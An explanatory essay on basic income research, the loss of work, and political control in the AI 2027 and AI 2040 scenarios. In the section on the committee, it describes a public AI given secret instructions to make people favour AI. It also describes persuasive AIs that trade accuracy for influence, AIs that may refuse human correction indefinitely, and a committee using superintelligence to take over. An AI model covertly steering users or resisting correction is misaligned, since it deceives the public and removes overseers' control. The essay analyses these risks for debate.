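*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on an American trial of something closer to the basic income in AI 2027. The trial paid 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years from November 2020, and paid another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison. All were between 21 and 40 and had low incomes, so the larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40 percent. The University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* reports that OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments. The project grew out of Sam Altman's belief that people may need a basic income as AI takes their jobs.

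Vivalt and colleagues estimate in the September 2025 revision of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that the guaranteed income reduced the share of recipients in work by 3.9 percentage points. An earlier version put the drop at 2.0 points. Recipients worked one to two hours less a week, and so did their partners.

They spent the extra time mostly on leisure. Participants recorded their days in a phone app in 15-minute blocks, and the researchers could rule out even small changes in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients became more interested in starting a business but weren't clearly more likely to start one. The new businesses were small, such as printing T-shirts or buying a vending machine for an apartment block.

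This is a little discouraging for anyone who hopes that people will spend their free time caring for their children or learning an instrument. But one or two hours a week is too little to learn an instrument, and people who have the whole week free might use it very differently, for better or worse.

The effect on wellbeing was disappointing too. In the first year, recipients were more satisfied with their lives and had better moods than the comparison group, so a one-year trial would have looked like a success. The difference had mostly gone by the second year, and by the end recipients were, if anything, slightly less happy.

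The gains may have faded in America but lasted in Sweden because the Swedes had more financial security. This seems more likely than the Americans getting used to the money, since the Swedes should have got used to theirs too. The Americans spent nearly everything they received each month and knew that the payments would stop in October 2023. Many Swedish winners still had wealth years later, or a monthly payment with decades to run. If this is right, people in 2029 would get much more out of a basic income that they trusted to continue than out of one that politicians could cut after the next election.

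A German trial had more positive results. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, studied just over a hundred people who received €1,200 a month for three years. Their mental health and life satisfaction improved, and they worked about as much as the comparison group. They all lived alone and many had steady jobs, which may have made it easier to save the money. The American trial's results are more precise because it had roughly ten times as many recipients, but neither trial is a good guide to the poor or middle class in the other country.

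Both trials had end dates, so giving up a job was risky. Alaska's dividend avoids this problem because the state has paid nearly every resident once a year since 1982. Jones and Marinescu, in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends before the payments began. The dividend had no clear effect on the share of Alaskans with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points.

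One likely reason is that when everyone gets a cheque, they spend more at local businesses, which then hire more people. In AI 2040, that spending would mostly create work for robots. The Alaskan dividend was also only $1,606 in 2019, less than the American trial paid in two months.

Larger payments might well lead most people to stop working. In the American trial, recipients earned about 16 cents less for every dollar they received. That is close to the Swedish estimate for 20-year-olds, though the two kinds of payment are too different to compare exactly. At 17 cents per dollar, it would take about $470,000 a year for someone to give up an $80,000 salary, and Benzinga's figures for the AI 2040 dividend exceed that amount well before 2036. But this extrapolates far beyond anything researchers have observed.

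### Paid work against the same amount of cash

In all these cash studies, most people with jobs kept them. To find out what work adds, researchers need to compare people with the same income, some with a job and some without. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues did this in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. They gave one group a simple data-collection job and another group the same amount of money each week without requiring work. A third group got neither.

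The job improved people's psychological wellbeing much more than the cash did. The researchers then asked the workers whether they would keep working for a while without pay, and 66 percent were willing to, even though they were very poor and could have used the money.

This is strong evidence for Jahoda's side of the argument. The two groups had the same income, so money can't explain the difference. The result is also more relevant to 2029 than the setting suggests, because few of the refugees had any work and Bangladesh didn't allow them to take formal jobs. Being without a job was normal there, and refugees still felt much better when they had something to do.

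But the refugees had lost their homes, couldn't travel freely and had almost nothing to do all day. An American in 2029 could take up sailing, study Persian or help to run a football club, so a simple job would add less. The experiment also lasted only about two months, and a dull job may become less satisfying after that. The workers were among the few people in the camp with a job, which may have made them proud, and a government that gave everyone a job couldn't reproduce that effect.

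### Retirement by choice and by force

Pensioners are the largest group of people who live decently without working, and hardly anyone looks down on them for it. Researchers have found that retirement has little effect on life satisfaction on average. In *Retirement and subjective well-being*, Bonsang and Klein (2012) used a long-running German survey that interviews the same people every year. They found that people who chose to retire became less satisfied with their income but more satisfied with their free time, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. People who had to retire were clearly less satisfied with their lives, because they enjoyed the extra time much less.

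Choice therefore matters a great deal, and it isn't obvious how much choice people have in the two scenarios. In AI 2027 they are "happy to be replaced", which sounds like choosing to retire. But someone who would have liked to work another ten years has retired involuntarily, even if she was treated well.

Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) used the same German survey in *Changing Identity* to study people who went straight from unemployment into retirement. Their daily lives hardly changed and their income was often about the same, yet they became considerably more satisfied with their lives. Hetschko and colleagues explain this by social expectations. An unemployed 60-year-old falls short of the expectation that he should work, which no longer applies to him once he retires.

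If a change of label can do this for a 60-year-old, it might do it for a whole country. A government could start by not calling anyone unemployed. The effect would probably be weaker for younger people. A retired teacher can be proud of her decades of work for the rest of her life, and her old pupils may still greet her in the street. A 22-year-old in 2029 has no career to look back on, and none of these studies includes people who retired without ever having worked.

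### When nobody else works either

The table shows how money, role and standing change in each case. AI 2027 asks readers to guess the last row.

| Group | Money | Role | Standing | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marienthal villagers | Much less | Lost | Similar to their neighbours' | Much worse |
| Swedish lottery winners | More | Mostly kept | Higher | Lastingly more satisfied |
| Americans on $1,000 a month | More for three years | Mostly kept | Little change | Better for about a year |
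| Refugees given work, compared with those given cash | The same | Gained | Probably higher | Better |
| Germans who chose to retire | Somewhat less | Given up | Kept | About the same |
| Unemployed Germans who became pensioners | About the same | Still none | Restored | Better |
| Most people in 2029 | More | Lost | Similar to their neighbours', far below the owners' | Unknown |

Being out of work would probably carry little shame at an employment rate of 8 percent. Clark (2003), in *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, found that unemployed people in Britain felt less bad when their partner was also unemployed or when unemployment in their region was high.

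Attitudes to idleness might take a while to change, however. Vivalt and colleagues cite a related paper by Broockman and others, which found that recipients in the American trial came to value work more and to think worse of people who don't work. For part of the trial, recipients were also more likely to report a disability. Vivalt and colleagues suggest several possible explanations, including more visits to the doctor and a desire among people without a job to have a respectable reason for it. Recipients had more money and worked slightly less, and they seem to have become more anxious about looking idle. In AI 2027, people have only a few years to change their minds about idleness.

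People have adjusted to something like this before. Physical strength used to earn men both pay and respect, until engines made it much less valuable. Many men suffered, but few people today would want to go back. Those men, or at least their sons, could find other jobs to be proud of, though, while in the two scenarios there are mostly no other jobs to find.

The effects of losing a role are harder to predict. Jobs structure the week even for people without jobs, because schools, shops and friends all keep to working hours. If nobody worked, weekends would be no different from weekdays. Clubs and customs that depend on the difference could slowly disappear, and people might find it harder to organise their time than unemployed people do today.

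But there is good evidence that shared free time is better than free time alone. Young and Lim (2014) found in *Time as a Network Good* that American workers feel better at weekends, and that unemployed Americans do too, by a similar amount, even though they are also free on weekdays. The main reason is that their friends and relatives are off work at weekends. If everyone were free all week, much of the loneliness of unemployment might go away.

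Marienthal seems to contradict this, since nearly the whole village was free at the same time and its social life declined anyway. So does the refugee camp, where everyone had time for everyone else. Both places were desperately poor, which makes them bad models of 2029, but they are the only cases here in which most people around a person had no work either. Company was not enough in either place. People probably need something to do together as well as the time to do it.

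It is therefore reasonable to guess that people with a secure income, a family or a circle of friends, and a career to look back on would be "happy enough". This is much more doubtful for a young man who lives alone and has never had a job. If a fifth of a country's young men were like those in Marienthal, the country would have a serious problem no matter how many other people were content.

If money doesn't replace the role a job gives people, the makeshift government jobs in AI 2027 may do more for their wellbeing than a larger basic income would. The jobs wouldn't need to take much time. Kamerāde and colleagues (2019), in *A shorter working week for everyone*, used survey data on about 71,000 British people and found that eight hours or less of paid work a week brought most of the mental health benefit of having a job. People who choose such short hours may be unusual, and they live among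 others who work full time. But if the benefit holds when everyone works so little, a government could fairly cheaply create a job for each adult who wants one.

The jobs would have to seem worth doing. The refugees were collecting information that somebody wanted. The sham office jobs in *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* would not seem worthwhile in this way. A superintelligence could invent a convincing task for everyone, but people would probably be upset if they found out. Work with people, of the kind Anthropic proposes, would be safer, because a lonely neighbour or a children's team would still want a person to turn up.

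## Do people still decide anything?

A government that can give everyone a job, or an income without one, can also stop doing so. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, Americans still vote, but the AIs that run the economy and the robot army obey a committee of ten to twenty people. In AI 2040, voters have more control, at least until governments hand some decisions to AIs around 2040.

### Ten to twenty people

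In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the AI companies merge at the end of 2027. The Oversight Committee then consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The whole committee has to approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out the AIs' goals and principles. Every member can also read the logs of what the others ask the superintelligent AIs, so nobody can secretly use the AIs to plot against a colleague.

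These rules protect the members from one another. They do little for ordinary voters, who can't read the logs and don't choose the executives. In the past, a president who wanted to become a dictator needed soldiers to obey him, and many might have refused. Drones and robots will fight for whoever controls the AIs. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo similarly says that a president can't do much with nuclear weapons in a domestic power struggle, but that superintelligence would be extremely useful.

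The committee could easily decide the 2028 election, because Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world. Few members support the opposition candidate. They still give both major parties equal access to the AI for tasks such as writing speeches, partly out of principle and partly because someone might tell the press if they didn't.

Equal access doesn't make the election entirely fair. The Vice President trails badly in March but leads by September, in large part because of a peace treaty that Safer-4 negotiated. His opponent can have the same AI write excellent speeches but can't have it negotiate treaties. The AI that the public uses also has secret instructions to make people feel better about AI, which presumably helps the candidate whose government released it.

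At town halls, people ask the Vice President who controls the AIs. He alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats, but the committee also includes the President and company bosses. His opponent wants Congress to take control. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, and most of the public accepts this. The election is the closest voters come to deciding who controls the AIs, and they vote without knowing who is on the committee.

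Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, thinks something like this could happen without a coup. In the scenario she described to 80,000 Hours, the candidate who offers the nicest handouts wins, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Qureshi, who interviewed her, writes that whether elections still matter might be more important than who wins them.

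By 2029 the American government also has a superintelligent surveillance system. Some people would call it dystopian, but it "mostly limits itself to fighting real crime", and the AI's skill at public relations smooths over a lot of possible dissent. For a shopkeeper, this probably means fewer burglaries. Someone who wants to organise a campaign against the committee has to worry that the system will be used for more than fighting crime. Campaigns usually start with a few people talking in private, and the system can find those people as well as burglars. The government might not even need to arrest anyone if the AI can persuade potential supporters not to join.

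### Does the committee give up its power?

The AI Futures Project doesn't expect this arrangement to last. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue in a note that intelligence will be so cheap that people can build AIs to find out who runs their country, and that people will then demand that the committee hand its power to democratic institutions. The committee could prevent this by allowing only AIs that hide the truth, but Kokotajlo and Lifland would count that as subverting democracy.

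The committee might give up its power because its members disagree. Some would prefer power to be widely shared, and if they caught colleagues plotting against democracy, they could tell Congress or the press. Congress would be helpless against a united committee with all the AIs on its side, but if the committee were divided, neither faction could use the AIs freely, so Congress would have real influence. Other members might then give up some power rather than publicly defend the less democratic side. Congress is also larger than the committee, so it is more likely to include a meaningful number of people who care about outsiders, and control could spread from there to the public.

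The committee might also keep its power. Some members may be ambitious and have no moral objection, and could purge the others or buy them off. Members who broke the law to gain power may fear what superintelligent investigators would find if they lost control. Seizing power could also be unusually easy, because the AI might offer a nonviolent plan with almost no risk of failure. The plan might keep elections but manipulate public opinion so that voters always want what the committee wants. The committee could probably then stay in power indefinitely.

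The rule that every committee member must approve changes to the Spec protects the public only if at least one member objects. Suppose the committee has 15 members and each has a 90 percent chance of going along with a takeover. If they decide independently, the chance that all 15 agree is only about 21 percent. But they wouldn't decide independently, because a member who sees 12 colleagues in favour has good reason to join them, especially if they are likely to win anyway.

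The AI Futures Project calls both outcomes plausible and gives no odds. Its summary of the scenario is gloomier and labels this part of the story "OpenBrain Committee takeover." Kokotajlo and Lifland compare the committee to the "Conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, a small group who can shape all later generations however they like.

Voters may not have much time to affect the outcome. The team thinks the main power struggle would most likely happen in 2028, and that by 2030 the members would know whether their hold on power was secure, even if outsiders did not. People in other countries have even less say, since voters in a newly democratic China still live under an American-controlled world government.

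### Ordinary policy and the final say in AI 2040

In AI 2040, the AI Futures Project proposes to avoid such a committee by making research public and spreading AI among dozens of companies. Kokotajlo told interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that this is why no giant company manipulates elections in the scenario's mid-2030s. A president who wanted to use AI to seize power would have to get past many companies and foreign auditors, and couldn't easily train a secretly loyal AI while everyone could see how companies train their models. This is a much better safeguard than requiring the committee's members to share their logs.

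Voters in the 2030s have real choices to make, including whether to have a citizen's dividend. But they would lose a lot by leaving the deal with China. Kokotajlo wants both countries to destroy the data centres they have built since the deal if it breaks down, so that neither can use them to race ahead. By 2036 those would be most of the data centres in the world, so Americans who voted to leave would be voting to destroy most of the machines that fund their dividend.

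The bigger change comes around 2040, when aligned AIs take over what Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. This layer covers dangers that malicious people could cause, such as nuclear war. If someone attempts a coup and tries to launch the missiles for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses. Humans keep the "policy layer", so the American president and China's leader still make day-to-day decisions.

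A voter could presumably still change taxes, schools, policing and the size of the dividend. She couldn't elect someone who would start a nuclear war on a whim, but few people would miss that power. She might also want to elect a president who promises to leave the deal with China. Alexander lists the deal's collapse among the dangers the AIs should prevent, so they might well refuse to allow this. Voters would then lose much more, because the deal limits how fast the economy can grow and which AIs anyone may build.

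Constitutions already prevent ordinary majorities from making some decisions. Judges can strike down a popular law, but voters can amend the constitution, and judges eventually retire. It matters, then, whether people could take the final say back from the AIs. Alexander hopes for AIs that people can prove to be aligned "or at least corrigible", meaning they let humans correct them. A corrigible AI would return the missiles if people insisted, so some of the original danger would remain. An AI that only followed its own good values might refuse forever, so people should know which kind they are getting before they hand anything over.

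People would also have to decide what values the AIs should have. Alexander expects each country to give its AIs its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and expects the AIs to then settle any conflicts through bargaining that humans can't understand. Choosing these values might be the most important political decision anyone ever makes, and a child who is 12 in 2040 would be too young to vote on it.

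### Why might the payments stop?

When the AI Futures Project compares America in 2029 to a poor country with giant oil fields, a note refers readers to *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. Laine also wrote *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* under the name L Rudolf L. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments and companies need people to work, pay taxes and fight, so they have good reasons to educate them, keep them healthy and listen to them.
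2. AI learns to do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply.
3. Money and military strength then come from AI, and the people in charge gain very little by investing in everyone else.
4. People can no longer put pressure on them by going on strike, emigrating or refusing to pay tax.
5. A basic income then lasts only as long as the powerful want to pay it.

The first step has some historical support. According to show notes from 80,000 Hours, Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that democracy could flourish after the Industrial Revolution because countries needed educated and empowered citizens to stay competitive. Fisher points out in *Liberty by Design* that companies, governments and armies fail today if enough people leave them, but that only the leaders are necessary once machines do the work.

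The last step is more doubtful. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an article for Epoch AI, observe that nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour it doesn't consider valuable, especially the elderly. Pensions continue because the elderly vote in large numbers, they have children who work, and most workers expect to be old one day. The billionaires in AI 2027 don't expect to need a basic income, so most of the pressure to keep paying it would have to come from voters. Basic income payments are therefore reasonably safe while elections bind the people who control the AIs, but much less safe otherwise.

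*The AI Pledge for Humanity*, a campaign petition, claims that an unconditional income would increase people's power because everyone could afford to say no. This is a good argument while employers still need workers. A cleaner with a basic income can refuse an unsafe job, and her boss may have to make it safer. If robots do all the cleaning, refusing no longer gives her that power.

### What happened in countries with oil?

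Norway is the best example of a country that handled oil wealth well. It had been a democracy for generations when companies found oil there in 1969. It has since saved about $2 trillion in a national fund for fewer than six million people, and it is still one of the world's most democratic countries.

This suggests that a country with strong institutions can become very rich without its government ignoring the public, which is encouraging for the United States. But about four in five Norwegians aged 20 to 64 have jobs, and their taxes pay for much of what the government does. Norway's government has always needed its citizens' work, while the American government could do without it in 2029.

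Kuwait is closer to the scenario in AI 2027. Oil provides most of the government's revenue, foreigners do most of the private-sector work, and most employed Kuwaitis work for the state. For decades Kuwaitis had an elected parliament that often defied the government. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis lost their main way of influencing the government but kept their generous benefits, which counts against the idea that rulers stop paying people they don't need.

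Oil states may keep paying their citizens because their rulers are afraid of revolt. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's king promised about $130 billion for jobs, housing and benefits. He needed human soldiers and police, who might have sided with protesters. A government with a robot army and superintelligent surveillance has much less reason to fear revolt, so people in the two scenarios could be in a weaker position than Saudis were in 2011.

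Starting as a democracy doesn't guarantee that a country will remain one. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson calls Venezuela the best example of an elected government gradually removing the limits on its own power. It had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. Venezuela was a major oil exporter throughout, though this alone doesn't prove that oil caused the change.

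Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found in 2011 that oil didn't make them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income from foreign companies. If they are right, it matters that the American government in AI 2027 gets nearly all its money from taxing or nationalising AI companies. However, the evidence that oil helps existing dictators stay in power is stronger than the evidence that it destroys rich, established democracies.

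### Losing influence without a coup

The intelligence curse depends on what powerful people want, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose their influence even if nobody wanted to take it from them. AI would slowly replace people in the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden takeover. These systems have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to run them, so each replacement makes them a little less responsive to what people want.

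A town council could lose control of its budget through a series of sensible decisions. It starts by asking an AI to check the budget, and the AI finds savings that the staff had missed. Soon the AI writes the budget. Councillors who change it usually make it worse, so voters prefer those who leave it alone. After ten years, nobody in the town hall understands the budget well enough to question it, and the town no longer decides how to spend its money.

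Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same thing would happen everywhere at once and each loss would make the others worse. Companies run by AI would have more money to lobby for laws that suit them. AI-made news and entertainment would shape what people want from politicians. A state that no longer depended on people's taxes would have less reason to protect them from either influence. Aligning each AI with its owner wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a company that kept humans in charge would still lose to competitors that didn't. Eventually, even the people at the top might only approve what their AIs suggest.

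AI 2040 spreads AI among dozens of companies and many countries. This makes it harder for anyone to become a dictator, but it also makes them compete, and competition pushes them to take slow humans out of decisions. A single Oversight Committee has less need to compete but is much more likely to abuse its power. AI 2040 reduces some of the competitive pressure by limiting growth and capability, so a country that keeps people in charge shouldn't fall hopelessly behind. But the limits don't stop a company from replacing its managers with AI, or a politician from doing whatever her AI recommends.

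One could reply that most people have little influence today. A single vote almost never decides an election. Stanger argues in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) that a few private firms already write the rules for the systems through which people read and deliberate, and that users of these systems have "no exit and no voice". Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in 2014. After accounting for what the rich and organised interests wanted, they found that average Americans had almost no independent influence. Other researchers later showed that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90 percent of these questions, and that the rich got their way on only slightly more than half of the rest.

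Individuals already have very little political influence, so losing it would hardly matter. A nurse in Ohio can't change American foreign policy today, and she couldn't in 2036 either. But nurses as a group can close a hospital, soldiers can refuse an order, and a government that loses the cooperation of most of its citizens usually falls. People seldom use this collective power, but politicians know it exists, and losing it would be a huge change.

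### Cash, shares or an off switch

If people can't withhold their labour, they might be able to control some of the machines instead. Trammell and Ho compare the main proposals by how much control each gives the public. Relying on rich people's charity gives the least, and they don't believe anyone proposes it. The table lists the four more serious options and the most obvious way people could lose each.

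| Proposal | What people have | How they can influence the machines | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash | They elect politicians, who tax and regulate companies | Politicians cut the payment |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A fund that the state owns | They elect politicians, who also vote as shareholders | Politicians spend the money on something else |
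| Universal basic capital | Their own shares | They vote as shareholders, if the shares carry votes | They sell the shares, or the state takes them |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Machines that they own and can stop | They direct, shut down or destroy the machines | Someone disables the switches |

Shares are safer than cash if a company moves abroad, because the government may be unable to tax the company but shareholders still receive their dividends. A state fund, as one very large shareholder, can put more pressure on a company than 260 million tiny shareholders who never coordinate. Saunders writes in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem* that President Trump has said he is exploring federal stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that pieces could go to the public. Politicians would have the votes if the government kept the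 shares, but citizens might have them if it gave the shares away, provided they carried voting rights.

Kill switches are meant to give people something like a strike, though Trammell and Ho admit that they might sound cartoonish and would be immensely dangerous if done badly. Suppose each American adult had a switch for an equal share of half the country's robots. If a tenth of adults used theirs, 5 percent of all robots would stop. In an economy that doubles every year, factories could replace that capacity in about four weeks. A strike would therefore need tens of millions of people, or machines that are hard to replace, such as power stations. Switches on power stations would also let a small group of angry or reckless owners cause blackouts.

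Ownership has a more basic weakness in AI 2027, which is that it can't replace control over the AIs that uphold the law. Shareholders depend on the government to enforce their rights, and by 2029 its enforcers are increasingly AIs that obey the committee. The committee could cancel the shares or have robots remove the switches. People would still be better off with shares than with a cash benefit, since taking someone's property is more conspicuous than failing to raise a benefit.

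AI 2040 offers a possible answer. If aligned AIs reliably prevent coups, elections continue to matter, and voters can protect their dividend even though nobody needs their work. They would be more secure than any shareholder in AI 2027. But they would also depend entirely on the AIs, and could do little if people had made a mistake in aligning them.

### An adviser that could persuade anyone

Elections are only useful if voters can form their own opinions, and AI could help them do so. The plan in AI 2040 relies on AI forecasters that predict a policy's probable effects for voters and politicians. Alexander gives this as the reason governments start making good decisions. A voter who wants to know whether a new tax would close her local hospital could get a better answer than any newspaper gives her today. Researcher Carl Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a very rich society could still have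 poor public debate, so growth alone won't provide good advice.

In AI 2027, some people in 2029 worry that humanity is becoming a society of superconsumers and suggest asking Safer-∞, the constantly improving successor to Safer-4, what to do instead. Others object that it could easily persuade everyone of its own vision, so an AI would be choosing humanity's future. But a superintelligence that can't advise people on their most important problems seems like a waste. The scenario does not settle the argument.

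Even an honest AI adviser can steer a person's decision. Suppose a woman asks whether her town should ban household robots. The adviser knows hundreds of relevant facts and can predict how she will react to each. She will oppose the ban if it starts with her elderly father's fall last winter, and support it if it starts with her son, who has stopped doing anything for himself. Both facts are true, and the adviser has to choose what to mention first. A human friend faces the same choice but can't predict her reaction nearly as well, and doesn't advise the whole town.

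Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In AI 2040, companies face pressure from governments or the public in 2033 to train "truthseeking" AIs, but *Plan A by AI 2040* raises the question of how well such training would work.

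Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest partial remedies in *AI 2027*. Companies could publish the principles their AIs use to choose what advice to give, and many people could monitor the use of the most powerful abilities. They also want broad groups to have the same AI, so that no faction has a much better adviser than everyone else. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* proposes an independent organisation to check how truthful popular AIs are, since people could trust them too little as well as too much.

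Consulting several AI advisers should help most. If the woman asks five AIs from rival companies and they disagree, she has to think the question through herself. If all five agree, they may be right, but they may also have learned the same bias from similar data. She could check their past predictions, which works well for questions like next year's unemployment rate but badly for the distant future. When Alexander tried an AI forecaster for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he asked whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and nobody can check the answer for well over a decade.

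An AI's record of accurate predictions can't settle what people should want. An AI could accurately forecast what would happen if a country banned household robots, but voters would still have to decide whether they wanted that result. They would keep more control over the decision if they asked AIs to forecast the effects of several policies and then debated the choice among themselves. This would take longer than asking an AI which policy to choose, and many people would probably prefer to ask.

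## Is comfortable dependence a good outcome?

People who let machines earn their living and choose their policies could still have long, healthy and pleasant lives. Some readers find that prospect wonderful and others horrible, often because they worry about different things.

### What do Kokotajlo and colleagues think of their own ending?

Kokotajlo and colleagues never settle whether a society of superconsumers in an "opium haze" would be acceptable, but their wording is mildly disapproving. People "give into" consumerism, as if to a temptation, and calling the adviser on the phone a "saving grace" implies that people need saving from something.

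Kokotajlo and Lifland's note on the long run is much more optimistic. It calls the outcome "overall very positive" compared with what people expected in 2025, but that is a lower standard than it may seem. A 40-year-old in 2025 could expect about 40 more years, some of them in poor health, and perhaps a pension. A life without cancer or money worries is easily better than that, even if she spends it in the haze. The note doesn't compare the outcome with what people could have had instead.

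It's also unclear whose idea of a good future this is. In July 2028, Safer-4 tells its Chinese counterpart that its American masters aren't yet ambitious enough to realise their destiny, but that it will one day help them fill the universe with utopian colony worlds. In 2030, AIs are shaping the values that will spread into space. The long run may be very good for people, but the AIs seem to have planned it before most people had thought about it.

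Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore seem to regard life in 2029 as a tolerable compromise. They warn about consumerism and expect something much better to follow. They point to Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* for what that might be.

### Three complaints that people often merge

People in a comfortable future might be unhappy. They might be happy but have lives that lack meaning. Or they might have happy, meaningful lives but lack self-government, which here means real control over the rules they live under and over whoever provides for them.

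A person can have happiness, meaning or freedom without the other two. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a man called Peer lives as software and can rewrite his own interests. He has carved more than 160,000 table legs and still delights in the work. Peer is happy and nobody orders him about, but his life looks empty. A devoted doctor in a dictatorship has a meaningful life but no say in how her country is run. A lonely man in a healthy democracy can vote and still be unhappy.

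These complaints also need different remedies. A perfect antidepressant would help the lonely man but wouldn't give the doctor a vote, and an election would do nothing for Peer. Showing that people on a basic income would be content answers only the complaint about happiness, which is also the one that studies of lottery winners, pensioners and unemployed people mostly address.

### Losing a job and losing the point of effort

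In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for in a "post-instrumental" world, where hardly anyone needs to do one thing in order to get another. In a review with the same title, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) describes the book's central distinction between "shallow redundancy", where machines do all the paid work, and "deep redundancy", where they also make most unpaid effort unnecessary. In the second case, nobody has to exercise or study, because tiny robots condition people's bodies while they sleep and an AI can edit new knowledge directly into their brains.

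Bostrom thinks shallow redundancy is relatively easy to deal with. People would need a leisure culture that taught them to enjoy art, sport, nature, food and conversation, and he gives historical examples of such cultures. People in AI 2027 in 2029 and in AI 2040 in 2036 are roughly at the stage of shallow redundancy. A laid-off accountant who wants to read Persian poetry still has to study the language, and she still has to exercise to stay fit. Deep redundancy might arrive in AI 2027 by about 2035, when Kokotajlo and Lifland expect much more dramatic changes.

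Bostrom answers deep redundancy in layers. Alexander describes them in his *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten as replies to people with stricter and stricter ideas of what counts as cheating:

- People could feel wonderful all the time. Technology would make this safe, and the pleasure could be far subtler than that of any drug.
- For anyone who thinks bare pleasure is cheating, the pleasure could come from rich experience. People with enhanced minds could appreciate Shakespeare or physics better than any scholar does today.
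- People could also be active. They could walk the dog, play cricket or make tea, none of which has to lead to anything else.
- Those who want a risk of failure could have artificial purpose, meaning goals that someone sets up deliberately, as in a sport or a climb up Everest.
- Finally, cultural ties create tasks that a machine can't take over. A robot can't fast on Yom Kippur for someone, or carry out a grandmother's wish that her own grandchildren remember her.

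The first three layers are a strong answer to the complaint that people would be unhappy, because they could still have permanent bliss if everything else failed. On the question of meaning, Bostrom relies more on an argument about what a meaningful life requires. According to Hammerton, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that people must produce something of value, which they couldn't do if machines made all their efforts redundant. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good things that already exist.

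A man can love Schubert's songs all his life without needing to have written any of them. Loving a person is different because it usually includes wanting to help. If a father's daughter is ill, he is grateful that an AI can cure her, but he would also like to have something to do himself. He can still hold her hand, and she may need that more than he realises. But a world that gave him fewer and fewer chances to help would be a loss for him, even if he enjoyed every day.

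Hammerton also points out that Bostrom never explains how to weigh meaning against other good things in life. If utopia offers ten times the pleasure and half the meaning, a reader can't tell from the book whether that is a good trade.

*Deep Utopia* is also an odd choice of guide to the long run of AI 2027 because Bostrom supposes that humanity has already dealt with the technological, moral and political problems of advanced AI. AI 2027 leaves open the biggest political problem, which is whether the Oversight Committee will give up its power. In a review titled *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Smith makes the related complaint that however equal people are in utopia, some will be more equal than others. Bostrom's book offers little to someone worried about the committee, though it may help with worries about boredom.

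Alexander complains that *Deep Utopia* contains several short stories but apparently none set in utopia. He isn't sure he could write one about people whose lives would strike readers as happy and meaningful. Readers who find too little about daily life in AI 2027 will find plenty of philosophy in *Deep Utopia*, but no description of an ordinary day.

### Would games be enough?

Artificial purpose depends on a claim about games, and the best account of games is in *The Grasshopper* (1978) by the philosopher Bernard Suits. He defines playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. The player has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole, but the rules forbid the easiest ways of reaching it. She accepts the rules because they make the activity possible.

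If Suits is right, superintelligence does very little harm to games. A golfer could always have walked up to the hole and dropped the ball in, and having a robot do it for her is another method the rules forbid. Alexander makes the same point about Everest, which climbers still climb even though they know about helicopters.

Suits imagined a utopia in which people can have anything they want without effort, and concluded that they would have nothing left to do except play games. A man who missed carpentry could build a house by hand even though machines would produce one on request, but his carpentry would then be a game.

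Carpentry can still give people purpose when machines do it better. The house and the skill are real, and the inefficiency affects only the carpenter, who enjoys it. Surgery can't, because a surgeon who operates by hand when a robot would be safer puts her patient at risk to preserve her own sense of purpose. People may choose unnecessary obstacles for themselves, but it is wrong to impose them on someone who needs help. This seriously limits artificial purpose, because many people find most of their meaning in helping others.

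Bostrom has an ingenious way around this, which Alexander finds a bit gimmicky. One person could arrange to be sad unless a second person climbs Everest, so that the climber would help someone by reaching the top. But the first person's sadness is itself an unnecessary obstacle, so both are playing a larger game. A football World Cup is a more convincing example, because millions of fans already care about the result without having to arrange it.

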